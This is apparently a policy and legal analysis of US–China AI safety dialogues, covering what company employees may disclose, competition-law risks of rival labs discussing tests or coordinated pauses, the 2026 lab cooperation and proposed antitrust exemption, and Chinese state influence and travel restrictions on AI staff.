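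Before a researcher could discuss the new way of detecting good behaviour, the company, not just a manager, would have to decide whether to give up the secret, and an export lawyer would have to check the guest list. Publishing the method first would usually be easier. Once it was on the company's website, the researcher could explain it to Zhipu as freely as to Tsinghua. Until OpenAI published its containment figures in November, an employee would have needed permission to mention the 35-second delay in its emergency stop, but now any participant can quote it.

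A Chinese employee would sort her statements differently. A Moonshot researcher could discuss test results on one of her company's open models, since outsiders could reproduce them. She would need to be more careful with results from an unreleased model. If her company had built agents for a government department, she would do better not to describe the tests of those agents at all.

### Is the safe part too general to need company staff?

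One objection is that a well-read academic could have made all three safe statements in the table. If staff may repeat only public information, organisers could invite an academic instead and avoid the legal review.

This view is largely right about prepared talks but less convincing about the discussion afterwards, because American trade secret law does not give an employer ownership of a worker's general skill and experience. Suppose a Chinese professor proposes that developers finish all dangerous-capability tests within 48 hours. A company researcher can reply that this is too short, that the testing software usually breaks on the first day, and that people will skip the slowest tests if they have to hurry. She has revealed no result, method or unreleased model. A professor who has never run such tests under a deadline might not think of these problems, and the other participants would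 have less reason to believe him if he did.

The duties also restrict speaking much more than listening. An American employee may hear how a Chinese laboratory organises its tests and bring a good idea back to their own company, if the Chinese speaker was free to share it.

Guest and Williams repeatedly concede that discussions might be more productive if participants could draw on unpublished information, which is also the slowest to clear. If participants want to compare recent incidents and a company sends someone who isn't allowed to discuss any of them, she will spend much of the afternoon declining to answer. A former employee or an outside evaluator with a few cleared examples would be more useful.

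## When do safety talks between competitors raise competition-law problems?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what rival companies may agree on and what commercial information they may share. An employee's remarks at a dialogue can therefore create a legal problem for their company if a competitor's employee is listening, even if the company approved the remarks in advance. Courts look at what the rivals agreed or exchanged, regardless of whether the event was called a trade meeting, a dinner or a Track II dialogue.

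Competition-law problems arise only when at least two competitors are involved, so an organiser who invites one company employee and fifteen professors has little to worry about. Neither competitor has to be Chinese. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, which were rivals, all sent staff to Geneva in 2023. The competitors also don't have to meet. If an intermediary carried one company's launch plans to another and came back with a reply, regulators could treat the two companies as if they had dealt with each other directly.

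Attending in a personal capacity gives little protection, because courts can hold a company responsible for what its employees do in its interest. They can also hold a host responsible for what people do in its name. In 1971 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit whose volunteers write safety codes for boilers, sent a letter suggesting that a new safety device did not meet its code. A volunteer who worked for a competitor of the device's maker had helped arrange the letter, and the competitor's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying the device. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had nothing to gain from the letter.

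### What American, European and Chinese law prohibit

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) explains that courts apply it in two ways. They judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", which means that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts usually apply the rule of reason to an exchange of information alone, but they may also treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement.

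Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union similarly distinguishes agreements that restrict competition "by object", for which authorities needn't prove any actual effect, from those for which they must show a restriction "by effect". The article also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2009 case about Dutch mobile-phone operators that a single meeting could be enough to establish a concerted practice. The court also presumes that a company which hears a rival's plans will take them into account in its own decisions. An employee who hears such plans and says nothing may therefore create a legal problem for her employer.

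China's Anti-Monopoly Law bans agreements between competitors to fix prices, limit output, or restrict the development of new technology or products. Companies can ask for an exemption if their agreement serves research, common standards or a public interest such as disaster relief, but they must prove that it does not severely restrict competition and that consumers share the benefits.

| | United States | European Union | China |
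|---|---|---|---|
| Condemned outright | Price fixing, limits on output, dividing up markets | Similar agreements, and some exchanges of future plans | Listed agreements, including limits on developing new technology |
| Weighed for effects | Most other cooperation | Most other cooperation | Other agreements that may restrict competition |
| Possible justification | Benefits for competition, but none for per se offences | Technical or economic progress that consumers share, if the restriction is indispensable and leaves some competition | Research, standards or public interest, under conditions |
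| Meetings held abroad | Covered if they have a direct, substantial and foreseeable effect on US commerce | Covered if companies carry out the agreement in the EU or it has substantial, foreseeable effects there | Covered if they restrict competition in the Chinese market |
| Penalties | Fines, up to ten years in prison, and triple damages for private plaintiffs | Fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Fines of 1–10% of the previous year's sales, or up to 3 million yuan if nobody carried out the agreement |

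Holding a dialogue in a neutral country does little to reduce the competition-law risk. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings in Zurich for chemical manufacturers who were fixing prices. The European Commission fined the consultancy as well as the manufacturers, even though the consultancy sold no chemicals and Switzerland is outside the EU. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2015. A university that hosts a real discussion of AI safety is doing something very different, but the case shows that a host can be liable for an agreement it helps competitors to make. China has had a similar rule for organisers since 2022.

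China's competition law is less certain to cover a deal between American companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its services in China, so an agreement between only those two might have little effect on the Chinese market. The law would clearly cover an agreement that included Alibaba.

### Three statements at a dialogue

Suppose employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba attend a dialogue in Singapore, along with some professors and retired officials.

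The OpenAI employee describes a safety test that her company has already published. This is safe under all three laws, because her competitors could have read it on the company's website and can't learn anything about its commercial plans from it. The discussion could still create a legal problem if the companies agreed not to test more thoroughly than that. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over a similar agreement. At regular technical meetings, they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. The Commission told the carmakers that other parts of their cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank, raised no concerns. AI companies can probably also agree on a minimum test, if each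 remains free to do more.

The Anthropic employee then mentions that her company plans to release its next model on 3 March. If the date is public, this is harmless. If it isn't, OpenAI could bring its own launch forward or take another month. A US court would probably apply the rule of reason and ask how concentrated the market is, how specific the information was and what the listeners did with it. There are only a few frontier companies, and a release date is very specific. If two competitors moved their launches soon afterwards, their customers' lawyers would call the remark evidence of an agreement. EU law is stricter, because the authorities could treat the disclosure of a future commercial plan as a restriction by object. When deciding whether similar conduct was coordinated, Chinese regulators also consider whether the companies exchanged information.

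There is hardly ever a safety reason to reveal a date. The other participants may need to know that a test takes six weeks, but not when the six weeks end. If someone reveals a date, the competitors present should object immediately, and leave if the conversation continues. They will also want proof that they objected, which is awkward under the Chatham House Rule, so the organiser's lawyer could keep a confidential note of the objection.

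Finally, the Alibaba employee proposes that all frontier companies delay training any model above a certain amount of computing power until they have better containment. Arguing that governments should require this is fine, but proposing that the companies in the room adopt it is legally very risky. Companies can't sell a model they don't train, so an American court might treat the delay as an agreement to limit output and condemn it per se. Article 101 expressly mentions agreements that limit "technical development", and the Chinese law bans agreements that restrict new technology. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, has also acted against companies for inviting a competitor to collude, even when the competitor never accepted.

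Felstead doubts that defending the delay as a way to prevent a catastrophe would work in the United States, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make buildings unsafe. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide that it was too dangerous for their profession. Felstead allows that frontier AI might be different, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a pause triggered by dangerous test results and monitored by outsiders, though no court has decided this.

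The proposal to delay is also the hardest of these statements to fix legally. An employee can publish a test before she talks about it, and she can leave out a release date. But a delay only works if the companies commit to it, tell each other about failed tests, check that everyone has stopped and punish anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that these features would prove to a court that an agreement existed. Removing them would reduce the legal risk but give each company a good reason to keep training.

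### The legal literature

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield were among the first to study this problem in detail, in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They examined forms of cooperation that AI researchers had recommended, mainly under EU competition law. One was a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building highly capable general AI first. Such a promise is attractive for safety because it ends a race, but this also means ending competition, which is legally awkward. Hua and Belfield thought companies could reduce many such tensions by designing cooperation carefully and involving competition authorities early.

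Two years later, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a specific scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause work on it and notify the others, who would pause work on similar models. The developers would then investigate the danger and resume work once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

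The scheme has several versions, and the legal risk depends on which one the companies choose:

- Each company could decide for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. This creates little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, but a company that expects the others to continue is unlikely to stop.
- The companies could sign a pausing agreement, which a court might condemn per se.
- Each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend than a direct agreement, although one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
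- Governments could require the pauses. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear.

Later work focuses more on companies' fear of the law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) looked at joint testing, pooled resources and shared information as well as pauses. It argued that the mere risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from clearly beneficial cooperation. Even a company that expected to win in court might prefer to avoid years of litigation. And even if federal agencies promised not to challenge safety work, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

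The practical situation has also changed since Hua and Belfield wrote in 2021, when a coordinated slowdown was a proposal in academic papers. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### The missing American guidelines

Lawyers also have less official guidance than in 2021. From 2000, the FTC and the Justice Department had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies would not normally challenge, such as those whose participants together had no more than a fifth of the market. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. The FTC voted three to two to withdraw them, and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs it, voted against.

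The withdrawal did not change the law, so a safety discussion that was legal in November 2024 was still legal in January 2025. But company lawyers could no longer cite the guidance to support their advice.

In 2026 the two agencies asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, replied in May that some technology companies wanted guidance on collaboration involving AI. It also quoted a former FTC general counsel who wanted clear rules to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* lists several other organisations that asked for guidance on AI security, including RAND, a research institute that often works for the US government. The agencies had issued no such guidance when that article appeared in the summer, and antitrust experts were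 still asking for it in mid-November.

Europe has more written guidance. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, include a long chapter on information exchange. Companies with a new kind of question can also ask the Commission for an informal opinion.

### What organisers and companies can do

The cheapest protection is a lawyer and a fixed agenda. The lawyer checks the agenda beforehand, gives participants a short list of forbidden subjects and interrupts if someone raises one. The list might include prices, costs, customers, unpublished release dates and plans to buy computing power. These rules make the conversation stiffer, and a retired diplomat may find them strange, but engineers who work on industry standards are used to them.

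Companies can also ask the US government for its view in advance, through a business review letter from the Justice Department or an advisory opinion from the FTC. According to Just Security, an answer often takes months, which is too slow for researchers who have just discovered a dangerous flaw in several companies' models. The delay matters less for an annual dialogue whose organisers choose the subjects half a year ahead. However, in a favourable letter the agency states only what it intends to do itself, and a customer can still sue.

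American law gives stronger protection to companies that jointly ask the government for something, even a rule that would hurt their competitors. Lawyers call this the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore sign a letter asking Washington to require a pause. But the doctrine protects only the request, not a private understanding to pause while the government decides. It also may not cover efforts to influence a private group's safety standards. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit filled a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not protect them, because the association was not a government.

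A closed dialogue is also mostly a conversation between its participants, so those who want this protection would do better to address their recommendations openly to governments. It is less certain how far the doctrine covers requests to Beijing.

Industry bodies are a more permanent arrangement. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which helps its members share safety information. Membership does not exempt them from antitrust law. The forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. If six American companies feel unable to discuss a threat they share, a US–China group that includes a Moonshot AI employee won't find it any easier.

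US law also reduces the damages that joint research ventures and standards bodies can face if they notify the government. But according to Just Security, this will seldom help with AI safety, because the work changes quickly and formal contracts often don't suit it.

### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cooperated in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began working together on safety in the summer of 2026 without an antitrust exemption. On 15 September, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the talks had been under way for several weeks and that OpenAI saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the work to cooperation on safety between airlines.

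Anthropic was more cautious. In an essay three days earlier, Dario Amodei had asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes both men. The two companies may have had different activities in mind. Lehane's comparison with airlines fits common safety practices, which companies can usually discuss, but Amodei was also writing about how fast the industry should develop its models.

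The waiver found little support in Washington. Ferguson, speaking for himself, said in a speech that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because the regulations could keep out competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In October the administration dismissed a request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", according to a Law360 headline (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

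On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement, largely through Amodei's essay and the public support it received from the heads of the other three companies. They argue that slower development makes a subscription less valuable.

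As Huamani describes it, the complaint relies heavily on public statements, and public agreement with an essay is fairly weak evidence of a deal. A closed meeting on the same subject would give plaintiffs more possible evidence, because they could ask a court to order the participants to hand over their notes. The plaintiffs also accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption, so they make much the same distinction as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

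Six days after the lawsuit, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body, to launch in late 2026 or early 2027. 李 gives more detail in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The body, with the proposed name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, write rules on reporting incidents and accredit auditors. The White House had considered a joint public-private regulator, but after Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia objected, it told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

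The White House's informal request may reassure the companies, but it is not an antitrust exemption. The planned AI body would be modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A federal agency supervises FINRA, and courts have sometimes held that such supervision displaces antitrust law. The AI body would start without government oversight, so it could not count on the same treatment. Some people in the industry already worry that it will shut out competitors, particularly developers of open models. A Chinese developer could raise the same concern if the standards became a condition for selling in America.

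### The proposed exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would give AI companies some of the protection they lack. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July, and members of both parties introduced a House version the same day. The bill follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks.

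The bill would allow companies to exchange information about certain serious AI risks, including help with biological weapons, loss of human control, and theft or distillation of models by China and three other countries. It would also allow them to agree to delay training or releasing a model if they first sent the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. That would cover the delay in the Singapore example, at least under US law.

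The conditions are fairly strict. A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct had another purpose. It could use the information it received only for security, and would need internal controls to ensure this. The information-sharing part of the exemption excludes any exchange of prices or costs. The government could still go to court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks, for instance by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

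The bill's exemption would suit a US–China dialogue poorly. The bill treats China as one of the dangers, and it takes its definition of a protected company from the 2015 law, which excludes foreign powers. American law counts an organisation that a foreign government directs and controls as a foreign power, so the protection could depend on how independent a Chinese company was of its government. The exemption also would not bind European or Chinese regulators.

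The bill may never become law. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that it had become part of the annual defence bill, but Bloomberg reported in the same article that any AI proposal had only a slim chance of passing before the end of the year.

### Is the risk exaggerated?

Many antitrust specialists think competition law already gives companies enough freedom to cooperate on safety. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a politically mixed group of them in November whether agreements to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. The most common answer was that they didn't, though guidance from the agencies would help. One expert recalled that industries had often used safety as an excuse for standards that kept out competitors. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at V&E,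 also argues that companies have more freedom to do joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

People who see antitrust law as a serious obstacle often have a stake in the question. The Just Security article says that company lawyers' fear of antitrust is a central reason developers don't cooperate more, and its writers helped shape the bill that would remove that obstacle. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also matter. A company that doesn't want to share its findings with a competitor can also use antitrust law as an excuse.

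OpenAI's willingness to go ahead without a waiver supports the sceptics, as does the history of cybersecurity. In 2014 the US agencies found that companies were reluctant to share information about threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies announced that antitrust should not be a roadblock to legitimate sharing. Companies had been far more cautious than the enforcers intended. Congress still passed a law the following year, because the agencies' statement did not bind private plaintiffs.

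The risk therefore seems exaggerated for most safety-dialogue topics, such as published tests, ways of classifying incidents and recommendations to governments. It is real when participants discuss unpublished commercial plans, which they can easily avoid, or a joint slowdown, which may be what some of them most want to discuss. Many of the Chamber's experts trust the rule of reason to deal with a joint slowdown too, but they disagree about whether a court may weigh safety against a loss of competition. One thought the 1978 engineers' case arguably ruled out weighing the two. Until a court decides, company staff can discuss with former officials how a government-ordered pause might work, but should leave if anyone asks which companies would be willing to start a pause themselves.

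## Whom do employees of Chinese AI companies represent?

An employee of DeepSeek or Alibaba at an unofficial dialogue speaks for herself, just as an employee of OpenAI does. Her employer is a business with customers and competitors. But the Chinese government and the Communist Party have more ways to influence that business than the US government has to influence an American one, and they can also put pressure on her directly. How much they do so varies by company, and an organiser can learn almost nothing about it from a guest list.

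### How the state can influence a company and its staff

The Chinese Communist Party has organisations inside companies. According to *The New Challenge of Communist Corporate Governance*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the 1993 Company Law requires any firm with three or more party members to set one up. The party committee leads on major decisions in state-owned companies, but the party's constitution gives it a weaker role in private ones, mainly promoting party policy and seeing that the firm obeys the law. The party has been pushing for a larger role. Between 2015 and the summer of 2017, more than 180 companies wrote a formal role for it into their articles of association, and a 2018 code made party organisations compulsory in firms listed on domestic exchanges, according to CNAS (2019), another Washington think tank.

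Party cells have real influence in some private firms and little in others. A research review by NKK (2025), a Swedish centre on China, found that their presence sometimes affects how a company is run. An organiser can infer little from this about one engineer. Xi Jinping has reminded party members that "their first identity is as a Party member", but there are about 100 million of them, and many joined to help their careers. Membership also seems to be less common among leading AI engineers than foreigners may expect. In *Built and Owned* (2026), WireScreen, a firm that traces Chinese shareholdings, looked at 52 leading figures in Chinese AI whom a news site had profiled in February 2025. Seven were party members, and these were officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive.

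The state also buys shares in companies, sometimes a "golden share" of around 1 percent that comes with a board seat or a veto. In 2023, a fund connected to the internet regulator took a 1 percent stake in an Alibaba media subsidiary. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) lists golden shares among the mechanisms that make Chinese companies' independence doubtful. A state-appointed director can influence strategy and senior appointments, but probably doesn't know what a safety tester plans to say at an unofficial dialogue.

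Regulation brings companies into regular contact with officials. Any firm whose AI tools could significantly affect the Chinese public must register them with the cyberspace regulator. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba are on the public register, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. Since every major developer has to register, registration does not show that a company is close to the government. Contact with officials also varies within a company, and a researcher may never meet one even if a compliance manager talks to the regulator every week.

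The regulator can also be a company's opponent. In September 2026, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* relayed a report that the regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. An employee of a company under investigation has good reason to be careful abroad, but the government would be unlikely to choose her as its spokesperson.

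Foreign critics most often cite the 2017 National Intelligence Law. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. If an agency questioned an employee after a dialogue, she would find it hard to refuse and could not legally warn the other participants. But the duty applies to every Chinese citizen, including the Tsinghua professor, so leaving out company staff would not remove the problem. The law is also not evidence that an agency has asked any particular person for anything.

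### Four companies with different state ties

WireScreen traced the shareholders of five Chinese AI start-ups through layers of funds and partnerships. It concluded that asking whether such a company is private or state-owned is the wrong question, because founders, large technology firms and the state all hold stakes in the same companies. Most of its ownership percentages are its own calculations from August 2026, and they usually cover only the Chinese operating company, not a parent company abroad.

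None of the thirteen direct shareholders in Moonshot AI's Beijing company is a government body, but WireScreen found 18 government bodies that hold a combined 18.1 percent through investment funds. The largest of these holdings, 7.4 percent, belongs to the national social security fund, which presumably wants a good return, and the smallest is 0.1 percent. The founder, Yang Zhilin, has 51.8 percent.

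DeepSeek has much less state money than Moonshot. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 81.6 percent of the company, and a national AI fund holds 0.28 percent. But that fund is the only outside investor with a vote, according to the reported terms of a June 2026 funding round. The state's larger stake in Moonshot may well not mean that it matters far more there than at DeepSeek.

Zhipu AI grew out of Tsinghua's computer science department, and the university still owns 3.5 percent of it. Government bodies own another 4.9 percent. Chen's *Zhipu makes AI products using LLMs* reports that before the company went public, it raised 2 billion yuan in a single year, mostly from government sources.

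Alibaba is a much older company whose shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. Beijing has treated it as a business that had grown too powerful. Chinese regulators halted the share sale of its affiliate Ant Group in 2020, and the next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. Washington, however, has treated the company as part of China's military strength, and in June 2026 the US Defense Department added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies.

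### State-backed laboratories that build models

The Beijing Academy of AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory also build large models, but they are not companies. The state provides most or all of their funding, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of government-linked Chinese institutions that work on AI safety. The Beijing academy gets its money from the city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology.

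Staff at these laboratories may use the word "safety" differently from their American counterparts. The Beijing academy's platform for testing models has a category called "safety and values", which covers whether a model helps with cyberattacks and crimes, but also whether it "maliciously slanders the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). An employee who truthfully says that a model passed the academy's safety tests may therefore mislead an American listener.

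A state-funded laboratory can be a good partner on safety. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a detailed process for managing extreme risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the laboratory used testing software from the British government's AI safety institute and that its methods were closer to British and American ones than earlier Chinese work had been. DeepSeek, a private company, was one of 17 companies that signed Chinese safety commitments in December 2024, but was missing from the second round in 2025. An organiser planning a session on testing might well learn more from the state laboratory than from DeepSeek.

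Some state laboratories are harder to invite. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes Peng Cheng Laboratory as less suitable for international work because of its close links to the Chinese military.

The Beijing and Shanghai laboratories both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that represents China in international discussions of AI safety. AI Frontiers calls the network's relationship with the government ambiguous, although an official from China's main economic planning agency has confirmed that the government backs it. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory could therefore attend a dialogue simultaneously as a scientist with her own views, an employee of a model developer and a member of a government-backed network.

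| Institution | Type | Owners or funders | Another tie to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private company | Founder 81.6%; national AI fund 0.28% | Helped draft a national data standard |
| Moonshot AI | Private company | Founder 51.8%; 18 government bodies 18.1%, all indirect | Registers its public models |
| Alibaba | Listed company | Public shareholders | State fund has a stake in a media subsidiary |
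| Zhipu AI | Listed company | Eight shareholders acting together 30.2%; government bodies 4.9%; Tsinghua 3.5% | Grew out of a public university |
| Beijing Academy of AI | State-backed laboratory | City government and science ministry | Belongs to the national safety network |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Mostly or wholly the state | Its director helps lead the safety network |

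People also move between state laboratories and private business. Zhang Hongjiang has chaired the Beijing academy, worked for Microsoft and been a partner at an investment firm. Sixteen of the 52 leading figures in WireScreen's report had worked for Microsoft, so some people who appear to represent the Chinese system spent years at an American company.

### Does a state tie help or harm a dialogue?

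Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than American participants had to theirs. They did not want organisers to exclude Chinese participants for that reason, but thought these ties might limit what those participants could say and change how others interpreted their words.

The pessimistic view is that a participant with ties to the state will speak guardedly, or even pass information to Chinese intelligence. A Moonshot researcher may keep to official positions because another Chinese participant could report a careless remark. An intelligence agency might also ask her what the Americans said. Her answers would be useful because someone who trains models can learn more from an engineer's hesitation than a retired diplomat can.

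On the optimistic view, the same tie lets an employee pass ideas to decision-makers. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that Chinese leaders invited prominent AI developers to high-level party meetings after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Liang Wenfeng also appeared before the State Council, China's cabinet. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’* reports that DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of thirty main drafters in a 2023 plan for a national standard on automated decisions. If a DeepSeek employee came home convinced that governments should tell each other when AI agents escape, her company would know whom to approach. There is no public evidence that this has happened after a dialogue.

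The best historical test is the Pugwash conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. As Guest and colleagues point out, the Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. The Soviet Academy of Sciences, a state body, chose the delegations, and its members needed permission to leave the country. Western officials assumed that some of them reported to the KGB. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a staff study that portrayed the conferences as a tool of Soviet propaganda.

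Some ideas from the conferences still reached the Soviet leadership. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants jointly proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests without a foreign crew. In December, Nikita Khrushchev offered President Kennedy three such stations on Soviet territory. But the two governments could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and the 1963 test ban treaty did not cover underground tests.

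Missile defence took longer. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash that defences against missiles would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through. Many Soviet scientists found it strange to object to a defensive weapon, as did the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, when the Americans made the argument at a 1967 summit. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences. The scientists probably helped make the idea familiar in Moscow, but the Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, including the cost of such systems and the fear that the American ones would be better.

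The Soviet scientists' ties to the state made them useful at Pugwash but were also a reason for caution. The most influential of them were senior members of a state academy, with a recognised role in advising the government. Their nearest Chinese equivalents today are professors at Tsinghua and directors of state laboratories. A DeepSeek engineer may never have met a minister and, unlike the Soviet scientists, has commercial secrets to protect. The Pugwash precedent is therefore a stronger argument for inviting well-connected Chinese scientists than for inviting company staff.

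### Chinese fears of American intelligence gathering

Some Chinese experts, for their part, worry that joint evaluations or red-teaming exercises could let American intelligence collect information about China's leading AI companies, and perhaps about sensitive industrial or government data. A participant in several Track II exchanges described this concern in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* in May 2026.

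In a "white-box" inspection, outsiders can examine a model's weights, training data or code. Many Chinese participants would probably find this unacceptable. In a "black-box" test, outsiders see only what the model does when they use it. That protects the company's secrets, but it may not be enough to check whether the company has kept a safety promise.

Chinese engineers have reason to fear that their answers about safety will also inform the US government about China's AI capabilities. A test of whether a model can break into computers measures both a danger and a national capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for dangerous abilities, and it also reportedly evaluated DeepSeek V4 and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. The Americans in the Thailand dialogue also kept in touch with the Pentagon, so a Chinese engineer's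 answers there would probably have reached Washington.

Geopolitechs also reports a wider distrust of American motives. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States, which has no comprehensive federal AI law, should lead the conversation on safety. Others thought Washington offers guardrails when its technological lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large. A company employee who repeats these views may believe them, especially if American export controls have made it harder for her team to get chips. But an American might think she is following instructions, because Chinese officials say similar things.

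### Refusals and travel limits

Chinese company staff who are invited may decline or be unable to travel. In July 2026 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the commission's first such visit in seven years. They met officials, think-tank experts and business representatives, but several of China's leading technology companies would not meet them. The vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, said that this "is itself a data point" (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*).

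Analysts told Razdan that the refusals reflected Beijing's increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy. The companies also had reasons of their own. Congress set up the commission to study the national security risks of trade with China, and in 2024 the commission recommended an American programme like the Manhattan Project to be first to build highly capable general AI. The visitors arrived just as the US government was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. A company might reasonably refuse to help with the commission's next report but still send someone to a private workshop on testing. Staff of four large Chinese technology firms had contributed to the second Singapore report two months earlier.

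Travel restrictions may be a bigger obstacle. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. China had long controlled the travel of nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but such controls were unusual for employees of private firms. According to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), which carried the story, the authorities chose whom to restrict by their importance to the country, not only by their rank or employer. Those restricted included founders, researchers and executives. Some engineers had previously needed only to report their travel plans.

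In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips (黃, 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*). The measures are not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many people they cover. Both reports rely on anonymous sources, but they fit the general direction of Chinese policy.

Since 15 September 2026, the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026, translated by Sinocism) has also allowed the commerce ministry and other central departments to stop a citizen from leaving China if she has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The authorities must normally give her their reasons in writing, but they need not tell her about the ban at all if doing so could affect national security. A researcher might therefore learn only at the airport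 that she can't attend a dialogue abroad.

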